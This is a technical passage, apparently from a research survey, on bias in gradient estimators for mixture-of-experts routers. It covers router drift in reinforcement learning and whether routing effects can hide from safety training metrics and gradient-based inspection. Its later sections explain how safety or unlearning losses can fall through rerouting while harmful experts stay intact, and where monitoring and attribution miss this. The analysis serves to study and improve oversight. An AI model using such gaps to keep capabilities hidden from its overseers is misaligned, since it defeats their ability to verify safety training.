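The number of draws needed, $n$, grows with the inverse square of $\Delta$, so a smaller bias takes far more draws to detect. Detecting a bias of 0.0032, a tenth of the true gradient, would take 51,200 draws of each estimator if the scatter stayed the same. Adding 2 to both experts' losses would make the score-function estimator so noisy that detecting the original difference of 0.096 would take 1,524 draws of each. Subtracting the expected loss as a baseline reduces this number to 33, whatever the level of the loss.

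Calculating both estimates from the same draws can reduce the computation further. Part of the scatter is common to both estimators and cancels in the difference, so with the baseline, 12 shared draws are enough in this example. Each draw also requires one forward pass instead of two.

### Readings that do not reveal bias

Many of the numbers recorded during training, most obviously a falling loss, look reassuring but are of little use for measuring the bias. In the gated two-expert layer, a router that starts at $d=-1$ and learns from the weighting term alone also lowers its expected loss steadily but stops short of the minimum.

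The gradient norm does not reveal the bias either. When this router stops, at $p=0.6$, the estimator returns exactly zero on every draw, which looks like successful convergence. But the true gradient there is −0.0864, slightly larger in magnitude than at the start.

Low gradient noise shows only that the estimates are close to one another. The gradient of a softmax-weighted blend has no sampling noise, yet it has the wrong sign in the ungated layer at $p=0.8$.

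An even load across experts can also be misleading. The biased router in the gated layer sends 60 per cent of tokens to expert 2, while the best router for the sampled objective sends 80 per cent, so the biased router has the more even load. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* shows that the gradients of common balancing penalties contain no information about the loss a different expert would have produced.

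Good final results don't show that an estimator has low bias either, because they also depend on its variance. In Havrylov and Titov's game, the unbiased score-function estimator beat straight-through Gumbel-softmax when messages had only one symbol. With longer messages, the score-function estimator usually needed about five times as many updates, and the biased straight-through estimator did better.

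Finally, two estimators can agree because they have the same error. Straight-through, straight-through Gumbel-softmax and ReinMax all wrongly return a zero gradient for the loss $3y^2-2y^3$ in the ungated layer. Comparing them with one another would not reveal the error, but one exact calculation with both experts would.

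## Router errors in reinforcement learning from rewards

The rewards that shape a language model's behavior come from people, programs that check answers, or reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's preferences. A reward is usually one number for a whole answer. An error in the router's part of the resulting gradient distorts this oversight signal.

### The policy gradient and the importance ratio

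Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy $\pi$, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of its token probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and the advantage $A(y)$ is the reward minus a baseline. This is the score-function estimator with tokens as the random choices. GRPO, the starting point for most of the methods below, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

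The formula assumes that the current model wrote the answers. But generating answers is slow, so training programs often generate a large batch and update the weights several times on it. The later updates are off-policy, meaning they use answers from an older version of the model. The importance ratio, $\pi_{\text{now}}/\pi_{\text{then}}$, corrects for this. If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the model generated it and has a probability of 0.3 now, it gets a weight of 1.5.

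The exact ratio for an answer is the product of its token ratios, which can become enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Most methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) justifies this as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product with one plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1. The approximation holds only while the old and new policies are close. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.0001, it gives 1.100 instead of 1.105, but with ratios of 1.01 it gives 11 instead of 21,000.

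Clipping and truncated importance sampling (TIS) limit the damage from router errors. Clipping ignores a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction the reward favours. TIS caps the importance ratio, often at 2.

### The selection term under a reward

Suppose a two-expert layer without gate weights answers a yes-or-no question. Expert 1 is right 40 per cent of the time and expert 2 is right 80 per cent of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the router draws expert 2 with probability $p$, the expected reward is $0.4+0.4p$, and its derivative with respect to the logit difference $d$ is $0.4\,p(1-p)$. At $d=-1$ this is 0.079, so the router should shift towards expert 2.

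The usual policy gradient gives the router no gradient, because it omits the selection term and this layer has no weighting term. The reward trains only the expert that ran. This happens even when every importance ratio is exactly 1 because the same weights and software generate the answer and compute the update.

If the router samples its experts, a score-function term for the choice would supply the missing part of the gradient, but it would also add noise because thousands of routing choices share one reward.

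### Router drift

In the second error, the router chooses different experts for the same token when the model generates an answer than when the training program computes the update. This can happen even with a deterministic top-k router, without sampling or Gumbel noise.

One cause of router errors is that each update changes the model's weights. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10 per cent of the experts activated for the same answer changed after each update of the 48-layer Qwen3-30B.

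The other cause is that training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so their rounding errors differ. In most networks the resulting differences stay small, but when two experts' scores are nearly tied, they can change which expert the router picks.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared routing in the training and inference programs on Qwen3-30B, using identical weights in both. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference program and passed them through the training program. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the two programs'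 token probabilities was $1.5\times10^{-3}$, compared with $6.4\times10^{-4}$ for a smaller model without experts.

To see how drift affects an update, suppose that in the yes-or-no layer $d$ is almost zero, the generation software runs expert 2, and rounding makes the training software run expert 1. A right answer then has an importance ratio of $0.4/0.8=0.5$ and a wrong one has a ratio of $0.6/0.2=3$, even though no weights have changed. The table gives the average gradient for expert 1's own preference for the right answer, with the average reward of 0.8 as the baseline.

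| Treatment of the ratio | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.240 | 0.36 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 0.176 | 0.23 |
| No correction | 0.160 | 0.08 |

The true value is 0.240. The exact ratio removes the bias caused by drift, but its estimates scatter almost four times as widely as they would if expert 1 had generated the answers. None of the three treatments gives the router information about which expert is better, so correcting the off-policy error does not restore the selection term.

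Many programs don't apply the first correction. Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the ratio into a software factor and a weight factor, which accounts for changed weights. The original GRPO includes only the weight factor, because it recomputes the old probabilities with the training software. When Zheng, Lin and colleagues left out the software factor in tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, training collapsed quickly.

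### Replaying recorded routes

Routing replay removes drift by recording which experts ran and forcing the update to use them again. Zheng, Liu and colleagues recorded the choices of the old weights in the training software, which handles changed weights but not differences between programs. Ma and colleagues record the choices during generation itself, a method they call Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. If $S_{\text{gen}}$ is the recorded set, the gate weight of each expert in it is

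$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S_{\text{gen}}}e^{r_j}},$$

where the logits $r$ come from the current router. The router can still learn how to weight the recorded experts. But the set is now a constant, so the derivative of the choice is exactly zero. Replay makes the route consistent and leaves the selection term out.

In the yes-or-no layer, replay would run expert 2 again. The ratio would then be 1, and expert 2 would get a correct, steady gradient, while expert 1, which the training software would have used without replay, would get none.

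Ma and colleagues measured the divergence between the programs and found that R3 halved it, to $7.5\times10^{-4}$. They then trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics with one update per batch. The table gives the best average score on four benchmarks and, in brackets, the step at which training collapsed.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 62.2 (60) | 66.2 (105) | 71.8 | 70.1 |
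| Base | 61.7 (105) | 69.2 | 70.7 | 69.2 |

On software engineering tasks, R3 raised the score from 31.8 to 38.6 and again prevented a collapse. It added about 3 per cent to the running time.

Later results for R3 are less favourable. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that it reduced the divergence but brought no gain with one update per batch. It also did not prevent the collapse when they left out the software factor. They point out that Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps and generated text at higher precision, which is an easier test. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that R3 cut the mismatch by about 38 per cent but left the reward curve unchanged. R3 added 1.9 per cent to the time per step on that system and 32 per cent on another, so whether its overhead is low depends on the implementation.

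Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a bias that replay introduces. Replay forces the routes, so the update improves a different policy from the one whose router chooses freely. Replaying routes recorded in the training software leaves the first update of each batch unaffected, whereas R3 alters every update. The first method worked better with two updates per batch, but with four or eight it could not keep training stable and R3 worked better. The researchers think R3's benefit outweighs its bias only when the data are stale enough.

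How much of this is bias depends on the objective. Users normally get the model's output from generation software, not training software, so if the weights are the same and only rounding differs, the recorded route is arguably correct and the training program's own route is wrong. This argument no longer holds once the weights have changed, because the recorded route then comes from an earlier version of the model.

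Replay also leaves other mismatches in place. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the layer inputs, gate weights and later layers can still differ. It studied asynchronous training, where generation and updates run at the same time and the answers lag behind the weights. R3 combined with a whole-answer ratio scored 34.0 at a lag of 1 and 33.1 at a lag of 8, but the paper doesn't attribute this stability to replay alone. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system that includes R3, warns that R3 may have only limited effects in asynchronous training, where mismatch has many other sources.

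Some designs change the routes replayed during training. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* selects experts noisily during generation, then replays those choices in training so that the explored experts receive gradients. But replay alone gives the router no signal about whether choosing those experts raised the reward.

*PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small predictor to each router to forecast its future routing, uses the forecast to choose experts during generation, and replays those choices in training. The paper also proves that the gradient error from replay is at most proportional to the distance between the current and replayed route distributions. For deterministic routes that distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound gives only the worst case for any route that has changed.

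On Qwen3-30B with two updates per batch, PR2 averaged 46.8 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6 for ordinary replay and 34.7 for GRPO. With eight updates, the scores were 41.9, 33.7 and 30.3. On OLMoE, the gains over ordinary replay were under one point. The cause of the large gains isn't clear. At the end of the two-update runs, the replayed and current expert sets matched exactly in 91.5 per cent of cases with PR2 and 88.8 per cent with ordinary replay, a small difference to account for a nine-point gain. The predictor also changes which experts generate the answers, which may itself help. It is trained to imitate the current router, and its training doesn't use the reward, so PR2 does not supply the selection term either.

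### Reweighting tokens and whole answers

Other remedies let the training router choose freely and change how much each token or answer counts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues proposed GSPO, which replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. They argue that a single token tells too little for its ratio to correct anything, and that a reward for an answer calls for a ratio for an answer. They also report that GSPO trains expert models stably without replay.

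The root in this formula steadies the ratio, but the result is no longer the correct importance weight. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the correct weight for the answer is 3, while GSPO uses 1.0011. So GSPO hardly corrects for drift. But its clipping range is so narrow (0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above) that this one token can remove the entire answer from the update. That fits Zheng, Liu and colleagues' observation that GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learns faster.

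*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. It compares training Qwen3-30B with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

Researchers disagree about whether GSPO makes replay unnecessary. In Ma and colleagues' runs with eight updates per batch, GSPO averaged 66.8 alone and 69.0 with R3, while GRPO with R3 averaged 68.1. The Qwen team, which introduced GSPO, returned to token-level ratios five months later. Using those ratios, Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that both clipping and replay were essential when each batch was used for several updates.

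*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces a token's weight more when its router scores have changed more. For each expert that the old router chose, the method takes the absolute change in the logarithm of its score. It averages these changes over experts and layers, then multiplies the token's ratio by $e$ to the power of minus that average. A floor keeps this factor above zero. The method treats the factor as a constant. When the researchers instead let gradients pass through it, a small model collapsed after about 40 steps.

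Their method averaged 77.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 76.4 for GSPO and 71.5 for GRPO. The model scored 74.2 before training, so GRPO made it worse. On the small model, they also tried freezing the router and two kinds of replay, but none made training stable enough.

This kind of reweighting lowers variance by downweighting tokens with high drift, but it biases the gradient if those tokens' gradients differ on average from those of other tokens. As in GSPO, the update does not compare the expert that ran with the ones that didn't.

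### Router Drift Control

Jin and colleagues start from the gradients of a layer whose expert set $S$ is fixed. With renormalised gate weights $w_j$ and $a_j$ for the dot product of the output gradient with expert $j$'s output, the gradient for a router logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j}=w_j\Big(a_j-\sum_{i\in S}w_i a_i\Big)\ \text{ if } j\in S,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Expert $j$'s parameters likewise get a direct gradient only if the expert is in the set, so replay changes which experts a token trains. In the four-expert layer with logits 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0, the current router would run experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the recorded route used experts 1 and 3, replay gives them weights of 0.85 and 0.15, and expert 2 gets no direct gradient from the token.

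Jin and colleagues call this difference a gradient bias relative to the current router's own choices. But their formula also gives zero for every unselected expert when the current router chooses freely, because backpropagation treats the set of selected experts as fixed in that case too. The bias they try to avoid is therefore separate from the missing selection term.

Their remedy, Router Drift Control, keeps the current routes and discards the answers with the most drift. For each layer, it calculates the share of an answer's expert selections that went to each expert, once for generation and once for training. The layer's drift is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, and the answer's score is the average drift over layers. Before each update, the method drops about 8 per cent of the answers, choosing those with the highest scores among answers of similar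 length.

The score compares each expert's total, so it can miss drift in how individual tokens are routed. If one token switches from expert 1 to expert 2 and another switches from 2 to 1, the totals are unchanged and the score is zero. The score is better at finding answers whose overall use of experts has shifted than at counting changed routes.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics with 2,048 answers per batch. They always combined Router Drift Control with TIS, so it should be compared with TIS alone. The table shows the best accuracy reached during training, both on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and averaged over two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

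| Method | ZebraLogic, 1 update | AIME, 1 update | ZebraLogic, 16 updates | AIME, 16 updates | ZebraLogic, asynchronous | AIME, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 57.1 |
| R3 | 63.0 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| TIS | 66.1 | 75.7 | 78.2 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| TIS with drift control | 73.9 | 75.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 53.0 | 65.4 |

Drift control made no difference on AIME with fresh data, but it added about 5 points with 16 updates per batch and in asynchronous training. This would be expected if drift control removes harm from stale answers. On ZebraLogic, it helped with fresh data too, by 7.8 points, but not in asynchronous training, so staleness can't explain all the results.

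Jin and colleagues did not test R3 together with TIS, so much of the advantage over R3 may come from TIS. They also did not try dropping 8 per cent of answers at random, a test that would show whether the drift score matters or whether smaller updates are enough. The table gives the best score from each run but no spread between repeated runs, and each AIME has only 30 problems.

Filtering also introduces bias. A discarded answer has no direct effect on the weights, whatever reward it earned. If unusual solutions or unusual kinds of misbehaviour tend to cause more drift, the filter more often removes the rewards and penalties for them. Comparing the rewards of discarded and retained answers would be a simple check.

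### A router trained by score function

*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does use the reward to train the router's choices. Its agents act in simulated environments, and the router picks one of four small add-on experts for each step an agent takes, rather than for each token. The router learns through REINFORCE, the score-function estimator, with each update weighted by how well the agent's attempt did compared with other attempts.

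However, the router always picks the highest-scoring expert, during both training and use. This biases the estimate, as it does in a similar variant by Clark and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues also penalise frequent switching. The penalty counts the steps at which the expert changes. To get a gradient from this count, they use a straight-through estimator whose backward pass differentiates

$$1-\sum_k p_t^k\,p_{t+1}^k,$$

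where $p_t^k$ is the router's probability for expert $k$ at step $t$. When they replaced this estimator with Gumbel-softmax, success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, went from 93.8 to 93.6 per cent.

This is not evidence that the choice of estimator rarely matters, because both versions trained the expert choice itself with the same REINFORCE gradient and only the penalty changed. The penalty is also an unusually easy case, since its value is 0 if the two choices match and 1 if they don't, which is known without running an expert. The expression above is the exact probability of a switch when the router draws the two experts independently, so its gradient is exact for a sampled version of the penalty. In an ordinary expert layer, the estimator has to approximate the loss of experts that never ran.

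The test could not have detected a moderate difference either. ALFWorld has 140 held-out tasks, so 0.2 points is less than a third of one task. Yang and colleagues give the spread of the 93.8 result as 2.4 points in one table and 0.8 in another. With three runs per version, a difference of two standard errors would be about 3.9 points using the first spread, or 1.3 using the second.

Success on this benchmark also depends only weakly on the router. Switching experts at random, as often as the trained router does, gave a success rate of 90.6 per cent, and switching every five steps gave 92.2 per cent. A router that had learned nothing from its gradient would therefore score only two or three points lower.

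## Testing whether routing bias can hide in safety training and gradient-based inspection

Developers judge safety training by metrics such as the reward, the safety loss and the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Some also use gradients to work out which parts of the model produced an answer. Gradient bias in the router is hidden if every measurement they monitor looks normal while the router's average update differs from the gradient of the intended objective.

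Whether a routing bias stays hidden depends on what the developer measures. Comparing the training gradient with a reference gradient might reveal the bias, but watching the loss fall would not. Jin and colleagues point out that two routes can give identical token probabilities while training different experts, so checking the model's outputs is not always enough. The bias comes from the formula in the training program and doesn't require any purpose in the model. A model that tried to mislead its overseers would be a separate problem.

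As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of hidden router bias. Such a test would safety-train the same model once with each of two gradient estimators of known bias, then check whether the usual measurements miss the difference. Published studies examine whether safety training changes the experts or only the routes to them, and whether gradients predict what happens when a model switches experts. Their results provide only indirect evidence about estimator bias.

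### A safety loss that falls because of rerouting

Suppose a layer without gate weights has two experts. Expert 1 gives harmful content in response to 90 per cent of harmful requests, and expert 2 does so for 10 per cent. The router samples expert 2 with probability 0.27, so the overall harmful rate is 68 per cent. Training can cut this to 14 per cent by raising the probability of expert 2 to 0.95 without changing either expert. It can also reach 14 per cent by lowering expert 1's rate to about 15 per cent without changing the router. A safety loss that measures the harmful rate falls equally in both cases, but after rerouting, expert 1 is as harmful as before, and a later change in routing can raise the harmful rate again.

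The selection term favours this kind of rerouting because expert 2 has the lower loss, so the rerouting is not gradient bias. The conventional gradient omits that term and would train only the experts in this layer. A more accurate router gradient could therefore make the shortcut more common. In layers with gate weights, the conventional gradient also updates the router, and we can only find out which estimator causes more rerouting by measuring it.

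Routes for harmful requests do shift in real models. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, compared a safety-trained model's router probabilities with those of the same model after further fine-tuning. Their measure, at the last token of a harmful request, is the KL divergence

$$d=\sum_i \pi_i^{\text{old}}\,\ln\frac{\pi_i^{\text{old}}}{\pi_i^{\text{new}}}.$$

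In three models, $d$ and the share of unsafe answers rose together during fine-tuning, even on 5,500 ordinary instruction examples. By itself, this is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow with training time will correlate.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. They added $d$, averaged over layers and 100 harmful requests, as a penalty during fine-tuning. When OLMoE was fine-tuned on data that included 500 harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to 62 per cent of harmful requests without the penalty and 5 per cent with it. Its score on the fine-tuning task barely changed, from 49.3 to 48.9. The penalty also worked in seven other models with up to 141 billion parameters.

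The penalty is computed from the router's probabilities, not from the set of experts it selects, so its gradient with respect to a layer's own logits is exact. The gradient also reaches earlier layers, which supply the router's input. Some of the benefit may come from keeping those layers close to their old state, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of routing.

### Restoring the old routes

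Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested directly whether safety gains depend on new routes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters with their method, RASA, which alternates between two steps. First, it finds the experts that run more often on harmful requests the model complied with than on matched requests it refused, and trains only those experts to refuse while keeping the router frozen. Then it freezes the experts and trains the router to route both kinds of request alike.

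For the test, they recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading each prompt. They forced the trained models to use the same experts for the prompt, then let them route freely while writing their answers. The table gives the share of harmless answers for three ways of rewording harmful requests.

| Rewording | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, old routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, old routes |
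|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Type 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Type 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the old routes, full fine-tuning kept 27 to 49 per cent of its gain. So two models with almost identical safety scores differed greatly in a way the scores did not show. This is the closest published result to a hidden routing effect, although it compares choices of which parameters to train, not gradient estimators.

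The comparison also favors RASA because its router had moved much less, so forcing the old routes disturbs it less. RASA's routing distribution differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.004 to 0.006, while the divergence after full fine-tuning was five to nine times as large. A fairer control would change the same number of expert choices at random in both models. Measuring ordinary abilities under the old routes would also show whether forcing them damages safety in particular or the whole model.

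Full fine-tuning did not steer prompts entirely away from the experts that RASA repairs, either. Those experts still ran 82 to 85 per cent as often as in the original model. Liang and colleagues accept that full fine-tuning repaired some experts, but not enough to keep the model safe when it uses its original routing.

They also swapped experts between models. Putting the repaired experts into the original model raised its harmless share from 0.10 to 0.74, so most of the gain did not need the new router. In the opposite test, restoring those experts' original parameters cut the RASA model's score from 1.00 to 0.31, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 0.92. This control is weak because RASA trains only selected experts, so many of the random ones had probably never changed.

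### Unlearning and bypassed experts

The same question arises in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that an unlearning loss can fall because the router avoids the experts that hold the knowledge. When they forced the bypassed experts to run, they recovered 11 per cent of the targeted knowledge after ordinary unlearning and 3 per cent after their own method.

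They also report that routing stability rose from 0.21 to at least 0.94. Routing stability is the number of experts common to a token's old and new sets, divided by the number of distinct experts across both sets, so 0.21 means that roughly a third of the token's experts stayed the same. They measured it on data the model was supposed to retain, so it shows how much unlearning disturbed other knowledge. The forced-expert test is better evidence of a shortcut.

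GRIP blocks the shortcut by restricting router updates. Let $u_j$ be the update to expert $j$'s row of the router matrix and $x$ a retained token's vector. GRIP requires

$$u_j\cdot x=0 \ \text{ if expert } j \text{ ran on } x,\qquad u_j\cdot x\le m_j(x)\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $m_j(x)$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest selected score. Selected scores stay fixed and unselected ones can't overtake them, so the token keeps its experts. GRIP enforces this only approximately, on small batches, because the full set of constraints is too large.

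An update restricted in this way is biased for the unlearning loss because it deliberately omits directions that would lower that loss. The restricted update may still serve the developer's aim better than the exact gradient, which would include the shortcut. Low gradient bias is valuable only if the stated loss captures what the developer wants.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the router's larger gradients, which they say make it the easier way to lower the loss. Gradient size is weak evidence for this, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's gradient. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy, giving more weight to retained data routed to the experts most exposed to unlearning.

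### A recombination test for gradient estimators

A fuller version of these experiments would combine the old and new routers with the old and new experts. In the two-expert safety example, the harmful rates would be:

| Router | Experts | After rerouting only | After repairing expert 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 14% | 14% |
| Old | New | 68% | 14% |
| New | Old | 14% | 68% |
| Old | Old | 68% | 68% |

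The usual safety test covers only the first row, where the two cases look the same. In a real model, attention layers also change and need their own swap. Copying the old router's weights into the new model does not by itself restore the old routes, because the router now receives different inputs. Forcing the model to use recorded routing choices, as Liang and colleagues did, avoids this problem for a fixed prompt but not for newly written text.

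To test for hidden gradient bias, a developer would train three copies of one checkpoint on the same data, one with the conventional gradient, one with a less biased estimator and one with a frozen router. If the first two had the same losses and refusal rates but different results in the recombination test, the choice of estimator would have had an effect that losses and refusal rates did not show. Comparing both estimators with a reference gradient would show whether bias or variance was responsible. Each method needs several seeds, because two runs with the same estimator can also settle on different routes.

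Telling a harmless share of 0.95 from one of 0.90 at two standard errors takes about 220 test requests per condition. Liang and colleagues' main test set has 100, so the drops of 0.04 to 0.06 for RASA are close to the smallest it can detect.

The frozen-router run is already common practice. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) notes that some widely used toolkits drop load balancing or router training after pretraining. A frozen router's weights get no biased updates, but its choices can still change because earlier layers keep training, and their gradients also lack a selection term.

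### Gradients that miss a switch of experts

Attribution methods often use gradients to estimate how much each part of a model contributed to an output. The gradient for an unselected expert's logit contains no information about that expert's output, so an attribution score at or near zero can mean either that the expert is irrelevant or that it never ran.

Switching a token to different experts can have a large effect. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* found that on the hardest tokens, the best of 33 routes raised the probability of the right token by 11.4 percentage points in the first expert layer of Qwen3-30B. In the last layers of three other models, the gain was between 11.8 and 24.9 points.

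Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, shows that the results of a safety inspection depend heavily on the measure used. Of the 256 experts across Mixtral's layers, about 150 made up 80 per cent of the total score for a prompt when scored by how often they ran, but only 52 to 58 did when scored by the size of their router gradients. The study used only ten harmless and ten harmful prompts, and a small gradient doesn't establish that an expert is unimportant for safety.

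Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, compared gradient predictions with the effects of real expert switches. They replaced one active expert in each of up to three layers at the last token of a multiple-choice question, then measured the change in the logit gap between the reference answer and its closest competing answer. They let routing in later layers change, and it changed in at least one layer in 92 per cent of the combined replacements in Qwen3.6 and 84 per cent in Gemma 4.

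Their explanation is a short piece of calculus. Let $f(t)$ be the logit gap as the old expert's output blends into the new one's, from $t=0$ to $t=1$. If later layers switch experts at points $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_J$, then

$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^+)-f(\tau_j^-)\big],$$

where each bracket is the jump at a switch. Gradients measure only the integral. More gradient samples along the path estimate the integral more accurately and still leave out the jumps.

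The table gives the average error of a prediction from first and second derivatives at five points along the path, for 24 questions.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the real effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Error, later experts free to change | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Error, later experts held fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Holding the later experts fixed removed almost all of the error, although the effects were still more than 90 per cent as large. Using twenty points instead of five made almost no difference. An inspector who fixes the routes can therefore get a prediction that passes every accuracy check but doesn't describe the deployed model, which can switch experts.

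Xu and colleagues also estimate the missing jumps. They record what the unselected experts would have output, predict how a replacement shifts later router scores, and apply the model's real selection rule to the predicted scores. This cut the error by 60 to 63 per cent on Qwen3.6 and by 22 to 47 per cent on Gemma 4. The method also found more of the five most influential combinations out of 32. The share found rose from 63 to 79 per cent on Qwen3.6 and from 78 to 83 per cent on Gemma 4, though the Gemma 4 gain was barely larger than its standard error. For now the method takes more computation than running the edited model, so it is more efficient to test a particular replacement directly. Screening all possible replacements is harder, because a layer that runs eight of 256 experts has 1,984 possible single replacements for every token.

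### Attributing an answer to earlier tokens

The jumps also affect methods that attribute each token of an answer to the tokens before it. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a blank baseline $x^0$ to its real value $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$A_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For a smooth model, the scores $A_i$ add up to $f(x)-f(x^0)$, the whole change in the output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, checked this sum on OLMoE with 60 questions. When the router chose experts again at every step, the median unexplained share was 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. With the experts fixed to those of the real input, it fell from 37 per cent at 50 steps to 17 per cent at 200. The unexplained share is much larger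 than in Xu and colleagues' test, possibly because the path from a blank input is longer and Nguyen used lower numerical precision.

The scores can still be useful when they fail to add up as they should. Nguyen removed input tokens, from both the prompt and the answer so far, in order of their scores. This changed the output more than removing them in random order did for 91 per cent of the answers' tokens. Adding tokens back in order of their scores beat a random order for 78 per cent. Beating a random order is a weak test, but whether a ranking passed was barely related to the unexplained share. These tests concern the importance of input tokens and do not show that the scores predict a change of experts.

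Gradients can also identify important experts among those that run. When Liang and colleagues ranked OLMoE's experts with integrated gradients, about 94 to 102 of the top 128 also appeared in RASA's list of 128, compared with 16 expected by chance. Training the gradient-ranked experts gave nearly the same safety score as training RASA's.

Influence estimates, which predict how training on one example affects another, have a related weakness. A simple version takes the dot product of the two examples' gradients. If the examples share no experts in a layer, that layer's expert parameters contribute zero to the product. But a training step on the first example can push the second across a tie in router scores, onto an expert that the step just updated. Comparing models retrained with and without the first example would capture this effect.

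Some methods examine why the router chose an expert, which is easier to study with gradients because router scores change smoothly. *RouterInterp* (2026) estimates how removing a feature of the model's internal state would affect whether an expert gets selected. The estimate can indicate when a switch is likely, but neither it nor a complete routing log shows how the new expert would change the answer. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) therefore separates the exact record of what fed into a routing decision from tests of how the model responds to a change. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on one combined prediction does not reveal the loss each expert would have had alone, so learned scores for each expert also need careful interpretation.

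Direct intervention avoids these problems. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model lowered the model's score for ranking correct answers by 29 per cent. Forcing a single expert to run brought the score back up to 85 per cent of its original value. If both figures refer to the same test, the expert recovered about half of the loss.

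### Reasons to expect a small effect

With deterministic routing, which is usual in deployment, the conventional gradient is wrong only for tokens that change experts. The error may be negligible if few tokens change experts during a short round of safety training, or if the experts they move between behave similarly.

Changes in routing can also matter less than they appear to. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran seven models on the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. Let $x$ and $g_j$ be a layer's input and gate weights without the example, and $x'$ and $g'_j$ those with it. The change in the layer's output is exactly

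$$\underbrace{\sum_j (g'_j-g_j)\,E_j(x)}_{\text{routing part}}+\underbrace{\sum_j g'_j\,\big[E_j(x')-E_j(x)\big]}_{\text{content part}}.$$

The routing part was only 2 to 6 per cent as large as the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Qwen3-30B had one of the largest routing changes relative to its layers' output but the smallest relative to this vector, because its expert layers add little to the vector.

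Caruzzo and colleagues then added the routing part alone to three models that had not seen the example. This changed 3.1 to 4.0 per cent of the models' next-token choices, less than half as many as the example did. Random noise of the same size caused 58 to 74 per cent as many changes as the routing part, so much of the effect came from the size of the disturbance rather than from which experts the router preferred.

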